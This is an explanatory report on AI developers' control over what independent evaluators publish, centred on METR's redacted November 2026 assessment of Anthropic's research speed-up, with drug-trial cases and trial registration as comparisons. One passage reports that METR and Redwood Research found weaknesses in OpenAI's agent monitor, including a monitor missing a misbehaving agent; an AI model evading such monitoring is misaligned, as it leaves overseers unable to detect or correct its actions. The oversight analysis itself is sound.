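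Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers to show some information about its safety work to evaluators rather than publish it. Some of this information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and must not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It had also engaged SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

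Anthropic chose all of these organisations. An evaluator can meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still know that the company decides whom to invite next time.

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Agreeing to hire auditors does not by itself determine what they may publish.

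### The November assessment

METR's first big publication under the new terms, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November 2026. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

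*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR made this disclosure at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

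| | Review of 20 October 2026 | Assessment of 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Who could veto publication | Anthropic | METR's redaction statement mentions no veto |
| What Anthropic could redact | Any part | Any non-public information |
| What METR told readers about redactions | That there were none | That there were many, and which findings they affected |
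| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's October review was published in full and its November assessment only in part, even though the November terms look better for the public, since METR could point out the gaps and its statement no longer mentions a veto. The difference in access probably explains this. In October METR had one document to discuss and presumably needed few secrets to do so, whereas in November its best evidence was the internal figures that Anthropic guards most closely.

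The number of redactions is a poor measure of a developer's openness, because a company that shows an evaluator almost nothing will have almost nothing to redact. METR's redacted November text gave outsiders far more new information than the complete October review, including results for models that the public had never been able to use. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The internal models' scores made that position hard to defend.

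### The table of missing evidence

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. As Bot Mutiny reports, the evidence it could not describe publicly included:

- **Key intermediate measures**, which presumably track progress at stages before the final benchmark scores.
- **Estimates of algorithmic progress**, meaning how much more a company gets out of the same amount of computation because its methods have improved.
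- **Details of bottlenecks**, the things that might slow research down even if AI keeps improving, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.
- **Details of forecasts**, such as the company's predictions for a future model.

A table like this shows readers which conclusions they can check and which they have to take on trust. An ordinary redaction right wouldn't guarantee even that, because the developer could remove a passage and any sign that it had existed. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect, which limits how informative the table can be.

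METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not everyone, held this view.

The public part of the case depends largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From the public evidence alone, a sceptic could still argue that very little had changed.

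Readers can't tell how much the hidden evidence should move a sceptic. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the benchmarks are only the part of its case it was allowed to present, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it. This ambiguity makes the redaction more harmful, because another competent analyst might have read the same figures differently.

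The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the material Anthropic removed included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

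None of this shows that Anthropic hid a failure. The categories in the table concern the speed of research, and nothing in them suggests that a model harmed anyone or that a safeguard broke. The case is useful because it shows how the publication terms work when an evaluator has learned something important that the developer badly wants to keep from its competitors.

### Two versions of one sentence

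METR was able to publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

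The difference matters because a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of stronger models, depends on that number. Cotra explains that the threshold applies when progress both is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and could plausibly be caused by AI. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as meaning that the company had already met it.

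METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because it matched the central estimate, but it left out the doubt, which outsiders needed to know about to judge how close the company was to its own limit. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reviews and evidently let this comparison through. That counts in favour of its claim that it used the right to protect competitive secrets and not to avoid embarrassment.

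### What outsiders had to reconstruct

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. She therefore had to work without the missing figures when she tried to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute used to grow at rate *c* and the gain from better methods at rate *m*, total progress ran at *m* + *c*. If total progress doubles while training compute still grows at *c*, better methods must now contribute 2(*m* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*m* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. That factor is 3 if methods and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods used to contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra puts the range at about 2.5 to 3, then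 widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. If computing power follows its previous trend, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate for the present to about 10. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

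The answer depends heavily on the weights assumed for labour and computing power. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, this requires about 6 times as much labour with equal weights, about 4 times as much if labour has a weight of two thirds, and about 16 times as much if it has a weight of one third. METR's table lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks as missing evidence. Both would presumably help narrow that range, and Anthropic's researchers can look them up.

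### Control over what evaluators look for

The right to redact applies only to existing findings, so it doesn't cover a check that is cancelled before it produces any. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as the time the check would take, but the public lost whatever the check would have shown. No redaction marks the omission, so readers know about it only because METR told them.

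METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no money from Anthropic, so the company could not punish it by withholding a fee, but METR specialises in assessing AI companies from the inside and can't do that work if they stop letting it in. METR also disclosed another possible conflict of interest, which was that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

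Interviews depend on staff who feel free to talk, and OpenAI let three people go over alleged disclosures to a testing group, which suggests that talking can be risky. A company has a fair case for acting against employees who decide for themselves which secrets to share with outsiders, and it has less reason to admit evaluators at all if employees can ignore the agreed limits. But colleagues who hear of the dismissals may become cautious even about things they are allowed to say, and an evaluator can't easily tell a cautious answer from a complete one. A fair judgement of the case would depend on whether the three had revealed a danger or merely a secret, which isn't clear from the allegation alone.

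A developer could reduce this problem by telling its staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with evaluators, and by promising not to penalize honest answers within those limits. This would also protect the company, since employees could no longer claim the limits were unclear.

### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the November assessment. He asked for the unredacted version by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

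On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full text or the omitted information. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". She called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. In her letter, she gave one general reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually.

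Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one. White's letter explains why Anthropic does not want its rivals to read the material, but giving a committee a confidential copy would not reveal it to them. METR's team had already read it on similar terms without destroying its value.

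Anthropic could still give reasons for treating the committee differently from METR. METR signed an agreement and would lose its access if it broke it, while parliamentary privilege would protect a member of Parliament from a lawsuit for reading out a secret in the House of Commons. Other legislatures would probably ask for copies too, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Committee members might also need METR's help to interpret the figures. These reasons support a supervised reading, perhaps with an expert adviser and no copies, rather than showing the committee nothing. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for this kind of information.

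### The trade-secret argument

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was to protect information useful to competitors, which White's short letter did not fully explain. Training methods cost much more to discover than to copy. A rival that learned which changes had produced the largest gains could skip the experiments that failed, and one that learned which bottleneck had turned out not to matter could stop spending money on it. Competitors could also learn from internal forecasts how much time they had to catch up, even if the forecasts described no methods. Publication would end trade-secret protection for this information and could not be undone.

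There is also a safety argument for redaction, because if AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing instructions for making it faster would add to the danger. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that after METR's assessment appeared, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

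Finally, developers can argue that they would let evaluators see much less without a right to redact. METR described its access as unprecedented, and Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions, was willing to accept them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise.

These arguments justify some redaction, but a company would make many of the same cuts for commercial reasons as for safety, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a doubtful one. Anthropic would lose money if its rivals caught up, whether or not the world became less safe. Anthropic also has sole control over what is redacted, so although METR can tell readers that it relied on a missing figure, it has no one to appeal to if it thinks Anthropic should have released the figure.

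METR's 2025 criteria help show that the redactions had become more significant by November 2026. The justification was almost the same in both years, and METR had accepted it in 2025. But only two of the 2025 redactions were material to its assessment, while those in 2026 covered most of the evidence it valued most. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason this time without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's competitive interest may have been as legitimate as before, but protecting it now meant withholding much more important evidence from the public.

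Some of what the public lost could probably be recovered without much harm to the company. METR could say whether the hidden estimates of algorithmic progress implied a faster or slower pace than the benchmarks did, without giving the numbers or methods. A second group of evaluators could read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion, which would show whether the result depended on METR's judgement. White's letter contains no date for releasing the figures, but Anthropic could set one. A forecast from October 2026 will be of little use to a competitor two years later, and by then outsiders could compare it with what happened.

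Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so none of these measures would satisfy her. She argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to check a company against. A second opinion from auditors who also can't show their evidence doesn't create that standard.

The trade-secret argument is strongest in a case like the November assessment, where the risk is the speed of research and the evidence for it is the company's most valuable secret. Evidence of most failures is easier to separate from trade secrets. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and reported publicly in October 2026 that they had found weaknesses in it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed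 those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. Learning that a monitor missed a misbehaving agent doesn't help a competitor train a better model, but it may help the competitor protect its own systems.

A right to redact "any non-public information" covers undisclosed failures as well as training methods, although the usual justification applies only to the methods. A developer could therefore use it to remove an account of a broken safeguard. Anthropic doesn't appear to have used the right in that way. An agreement could prevent such use by listing what the developer may remove, such as training methods, computing figures, plans for unreleased products and instructions for attacks, and by stating that the evaluator may always publish the nature and seriousness of any failure it finds.

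## Drug trials in which the sponsor could block publication

Anthropic held a veto over METR's October 2026 review and did not use it. Drug companies have often held similar rights over university trials they paid for. Two disputes from the 1990s show how a company could use these rights, and researchers have since read hundreds of trial plans to find out how common such rights were.

### The thyroid drug comparison

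Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. One brand, Synthroid, came to dominate an American market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker claimed that competing products weren't equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with three competitors. According to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), Dong had already published a letter supporting the brand-name products, and both sides expected the results to favour Synthroid. Rennie wasn't neutral, since he was a deputy editor of *JAMA*, the medical journal that eventually published the study, but he bases much of his account on letters and memos from the time.

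The contract Dong signed in May 1988 made her data confidential and barred her from publishing them without Flint's written consent. She assumed this was routine.

Patients took each of the four products for at least six weeks, in random order, and the researchers didn't know which was which. By the end of 1990 Dong had sent the company the results. The four products were *bioequivalent*, meaning that patients' bodies absorbed about the same amount of the hormone from each, at about the same rate.

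Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It criticised how Dong had selected patients and analysed the data, and questioned whether the patients had taken their pills and how reliable the blood tests were. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems that were easy to correct. Boots had approved the statistical methods in advance, and its representatives had visited about three times a year to check the work.

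Some of the scientific disagreement was real. When the company's staff reanalysed the data, they corrected for patients' starting hormone levels and concluded that the products did not have equivalent effects. Dong's team considered this correction inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels. Rennie conceded that one important long-term measure, though similar on average, differed in individual patients, which could matter to someone switching products.

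*JAMA* accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. One university lawyer had told her that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one decided that the university would not defend Dong and her coauthors if Boots sued. Boots was about to be sold, and the university feared that the company could claim large damages. Later that year, while the clause still kept Dong from publishing, the company's staff published their reanalysis of her data in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor. They didn't acknowledge the people who had done the study.

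It also made it harder for other doctors to help her. The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Boots's successor, Knoll, debated a motion to ask the company to release the paper. Members could not judge a study they hadn't read, and its senior author stayed away from the debate, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the study. The motion narrowly failed.

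Knoll stopped blocking the paper in November 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute and the US Food and Drug Administration accused the company of misbranding Synthroid. *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997 without changing its content. Dong's team estimated that patients would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generic versions (Los Angeles Times, 1997). At that rate, the savings over the six years since the study ended would have exceeded $2 billion, although doctors would not have switched all those patients at once.

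The lawyers' reading of the clause directly explains only the last 27 months of the delay. Before that, more than three years passed between the results and the paper's submission to *JAMA*, while the company raised one objection after another. A contract that gave the company only a right to comment, with no deadline, could have allowed much of the same delay.

The scientific argument continued after publication. Wartofsky (1997), in *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations*, criticised the study's shortcomings at length. But doctors could now read the study and its critics and judge for themselves, which they couldn't do while only the company was publishing.

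### The warning about deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone. The drug removes excess iron from people who need regular transfusions for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. The drug maker Apotex sponsored two trials of deferiprone at the hospital. The contract for the trial comparing it with the standard treatment let Apotex control any release of data during the trial and for a year afterwards. The contract for the other, a long-term study, had no confidentiality clause.

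These details come from the Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Olivieri Report* (2001), the result of a two-year inquiry. The association had already intervened in the dispute, but the inquiry relied mainly on documents and set out its evidence at length.

In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from the long-term study that the drug was keeping iron at acceptable levels in only a minority of patients. Too much iron damages major organs, so a drug that stops working is dangerous. The chair of the hospital's ethics board told her to revise the information that patients received. On 24 May, four days after she submitted the new wording, Apotex ended both trials. In a voicemail, an Apotex executive warned her of legal action if she told patients what she had found.

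Apotex argued that Olivieri had misread the data and that the warning would misinform patients. Doctors running its trials elsewhere did not think her report was serious enough to send to their own ethics boards, and a panel of experts convened by the company favoured the company's interpretation. But those doctors' patients hadn't taken the drug for long, and two of the panel's four members later made public statements that cast doubt on its conclusions. An English group published essentially the same finding as Olivieri's that year.

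The inquiry decided that patients had a right to the warning regardless of who was correct. People agree to join a trial based on what they know about the risks. If the investigator has reasonable grounds to believe there is a new risk, participants need to hear about it to decide whether to continue.

Olivieri had told the patients and their doctors about the risk by late July 1996, about two months after Apotex's first threat. She met the Canadian drug regulator in August, published summaries of her findings in December, and published a full article in 1998. In early 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and again told patients promptly despite new legal warnings.

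Olivieri got her warning out much faster than Dong, probably in part because she had an instruction from the ethics board and legal help from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors. Before she met the regulator, the association agreed to cover her if Apotex sued over what she disclosed at the meeting. The hospital and university gave her no effective support until early 1999.

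CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that a review commissioned by the hospital faulted her in December 1998 for failing to protect her patients adequately. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders, then restored her authority later that month under an agreement. CAUT's inquiry concluded that the criticism rested on incomplete, incorrect and false testimony. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* discusses later decisions by three independent bodies and describes her exoneration.

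Doctors in Canada, the United States and Europe now prescribe deferiprone despite its risks. Patients needed the warning to decide whether to take it.

Apotex's legal position was weaker than it implied in its letters. Both risks had emerged from the long-term study, whose contract had no confidentiality clause, but nobody seems to have realised during the dispute that this mattered. A law professor later advised the inquiry that even the clause in the other contract was void if it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a significant risk. The threats still had some effect. In 1997, on legal advice, Olivieri withdrew a conference presentation, and she changed her mind only after learning that a colleague would present more favourable results with an Apotex employee.

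### How common the terms were

These disputes became public because the researchers fought back, so we can't tell from them how many others gave in. Research teams have tried to measure how common the terms were by reading trial *protocols*, the plans that researchers submit to ethics committees.

In *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (2006), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 44 Danish trial protocols from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, so it could have prevented publication. Another 18 contained other constraints. For example, sponsors could delay publication by demanding repeated analyses or by claiming they couldn't afford the analyses. None of the published papers mentioned these constraints. The team found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

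A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), covered trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 647 protocols with industry involvement, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of these let the company veto a manuscript or at least review it. The wording was often too ambiguous for the researchers to separate the two, so the 393 may include protocols that allowed only review.

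In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) checked what patients learned before they agreed to take part in 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. A company was the main or only sponsor of 32 of these trials.

| Where and when approved | Protocols | With constraints on publication | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|
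| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) | No published paper mentioned them |
| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 456 that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) | 45 of 240 published papers reported them |
| Denmark, 2012–13 | 32 with a company as main sponsor | 29 (91%) | No patient consent form mentioned them |

Some papers were misleading as well as incomplete. Kasenda and colleagues checked the protocols for 25 papers whose authors suggested that they had been free to publish, and found that 18 of the protocols restricted publication.

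American medical schools described stricter standards when Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed them in 2004. Of the 107 that responded, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish results. But half would let the sponsor write the article, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) likewise reported that most schools no longer let sponsors suppress negative results but many allowed other kinds of influence. The survey didn't examine actual contracts, which can differ from a school's policy. Dong signed a contract that let the sponsor veto publication, although her university prohibited such vetoes.

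The right to publish is also less useful to a researcher who can't see all the data. According to Duke Health, in an earlier survey of American medical schools, the median school reported that only 1% of its agreements guaranteed authors access to the full results of a trial run at several sites. Most gave researchers the data from their own site. A pilot customer is usually in the same position, because it knows how the software performed on its own work but not on other customers' work.

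It is much harder to establish how often companies used these powers. Kasenda and colleagues found published papers for 61% of the trials with constraints and 72% of those without. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the second group had only 39 trials. Academics rather than companies had sponsored most of those 39. In a survey of 2,100 life scientists that Rennie describes, about 5% had delayed publication by more than six months at least partly to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The survey didn't establish whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

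Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to read the Danish protocols from 2012 and 2013, and these agreements prevented them from sharing their detailed data. When Gøtzsche and colleagues requested protocols from the same period, they received complete versions of 34 of the 36 non-commercial protocols but only 17 of the 34 commercial ones, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*.

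### Rules for contracts

The University of California gave sponsors at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus another 60 if someone needed to file a patent application. The rule failed in Dong's case because nobody checked her contract. Until 1993 the university did not require a central office to review all such agreements, and its lawyer saw hers only after she had signed it.

The University of Toronto had a weaker rule that let sponsors keep results confidential for a year after a project ended, so Olivieri's contract for the comparison trial complied with university policy. In 2001 the university and its affiliated hospitals announced that they would no longer accept clauses that companies could use to deter researchers from disclosing risks to patients.

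An international committee of medical journal editors told authors to avoid agreements that interfered with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Editors could refuse to consider a paper if the sponsor had controlled the right to publish it. But they can't easily enforce this because few authors disclose their agreements.

The Danish figures suggest that these efforts did little to reduce constraints overall, since 91% of company-sponsored trials still had them in 2012 and 2013. But the studies counted mild constraints along with severe ones, so vetoes could have become rarer without changing the total. Some later terms were still severe. In 13 of the 42 trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments on their manuscripts, which let the company change what they wrote.

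Universities worried that sponsors would take their money to institutions with looser rules. CAUT's inquiry therefore recommended that public research funders require every institution they support to ban clauses that restrict disclosure of risks, so that a company would gain less by taking its trials elsewhere.

### What AI testers could copy

The University of California's time limit would be easy to adapt. An evaluator's contract could give the developer 30 days to point out errors and request redactions, then let the evaluator publish even if the developer still disagreed. The extra 60 days would bring the limit to the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for repairs. AI testers might want a shorter period because developers replace their models often.

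Using Toronto's later rule as a model, pilot customers could accept confidentiality for designs and prices but insist on an exception for warnings about danger. A developer would find this narrower request harder to refuse. Red-teamers could ask for the same exception, with a delay for details that would help attackers.

Without needing a developer's agreement, a hospital or university could require staff to send beta-test terms to its legal office before accepting them, and refuse any that ban safety warnings. Dong withdrew her paper after learning that her university wouldn't defend her, so evaluators could also arrange legal cover in advance.

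Universities had more bargaining power than most AI testers do. Drug companies needed trials to get their products approved, and they needed reputable researchers with access to patients to run them. AI developers can usually release a model without a particular outsider's help, and if one pilot customer refuses the terms, another may accept them. Evaluators may gain some leverage now that six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but the companies can still choose auditors who ask for less. A shared minimum standard would help evaluators for the same reason that CAUT's inquiry recommended one for universities.

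Journals would also have less influence over AI developers than over drug companies. A favourable paper in a respected medical journal helps a company sell a drug to doctors, so an editor's refusal to publish can hurt sales. AI companies announce their results in their own system cards and blog posts, and customers buy the products anyway.

Olivieri also had a legal and ethical duty to warn her patients, which strengthened her case against the contract. An insurer that finds a fault in an AI model has no comparable duty to the model's other customers. A hospital does have duties to its patients, so a doctor might argue that no NDA can stop them from telling a patient that an AI tool misread a scan. The argument would be much weaker for a warning to another hospital, and the support cited for it here is a Canadian professor's opinion rather than a court ruling.

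Academic researchers also need publications to advance their careers, whereas pilot customers often have their own reasons to keep quiet. Better contracts would therefore still leave many failed pilots unreported. Medicine has the same problem with trials that nobody writes up, which is one reason it turned to public registers.

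## Trial registration and results reporting in medicine

A trial register is a public list of studies that gives each one's sponsor, planned outcomes and expected end date. *Trial registration* means entering a study in the register before it begins. *Results reporting* is the duty to post the results by a deadline, whatever they show. Neither rule depends on why a result is missing, so together they can expose both trials that a contract kept secret and trials that nobody wrote up.

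### The missing antidepressant trials

Unpublished drug trials are usually as hard to count as suppressed AI failures, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has records of many of them. A company seeking approval for a drug must tell the agency in advance which trials it will rely on and how it will analyse them, and later submit the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these records with the results published in medical journals. The records covered 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

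| FDA's judgement | Studies | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the result look positive when the FDA disagreed | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Doctors who read every article would have seen 51 studies, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 studies (51%) positive. Positive studies were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a form that agreed with the FDA's judgment, a slightly larger gap than the tenfold one assumed in the example of the twenty pilots.

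The 11 misleading articles reported the trials but obscured their failures. A trial's plan names a *primary outcome*, the main measure for deciding whether the drug worked. In all 11 cases, the drug showed no significant benefit on that measure, and the article presented a better result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the primary outcome result altogether.

Turner and colleagues also compared *effect sizes*, which express the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations of patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's full records, so the published literature overstated the benefit by about a third. For the published studies alone, the FDA's figures averaged 0.37. The missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation. The other 0.04 or so comes from misleading journal articles about the published trials, which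 forcing companies to publish every trial would not have corrected.

Turner and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for the gaps. Sponsors may have withheld results, perhaps using veto clauses, or journals may have rejected papers about drugs that didn't work.

### From a lawsuit to a legal deadline

The US government opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the New York Attorney General's office, which had recently won its case against Network Associates' ban on benchmarks, sued the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine. The company settled for $2.5 million. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes the case as being about suppressed trial results that showed the drug increased suicidal thoughts in children.

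In the same year, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. The rule applied from 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). This rule is easier to enforce than the editors' advice against restrictive contracts, because anyone can compare a registration date with a trial's start date. But many journals that officially follow the policy publish trials registered late or not at all.

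The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) required sponsors to register many trials and report the results. Sponsors must post results within a year of the *primary completion date*, when the last patient has the final measurement for the primary outcome. *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide from the law firm Foley, notes that the duty covers both positive and negative results, whether or not the product is ever approved. A sponsor can get a temporary delay for a product that is not yet on the market, but it can't keep a bad result secret permanently by abandoning the product, as a company could under Airship's beta terms.

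The Act left it so unclear which trials it covered that the health department wrote a more detailed regulation, the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017. The first results under it were due a year later. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The law still does not cover most studies on the register. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the exempt types, which include observational studies, tests of behavioural treatments and phase 1 trials (the earliest tests of a drug in people).

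When results are overdue, the FDA normally sends the sponsor a warning called a pre-notice. If that doesn't work, it can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and 30 days later it can start fining the sponsor. The maximum fine is now $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A year of fines on a single trial could reach $5.4 million, about twice what GlaxoSmithKline paid.

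### Did registration change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

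Registration could cause such a fall by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking helpful on any one measure, and a trial uses ten unrelated measures. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers could have presented that measure as their main outcome, the share of positive trials might have looked much as it did before 2000.

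Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare the treatment with an existing drug, which would have been a harder test than a placebo. Unpublished negative trials can't explain the change either, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Two other changes could explain it: ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Every trial in the earlier period was unregistered and every trial in the later one was registered, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause.

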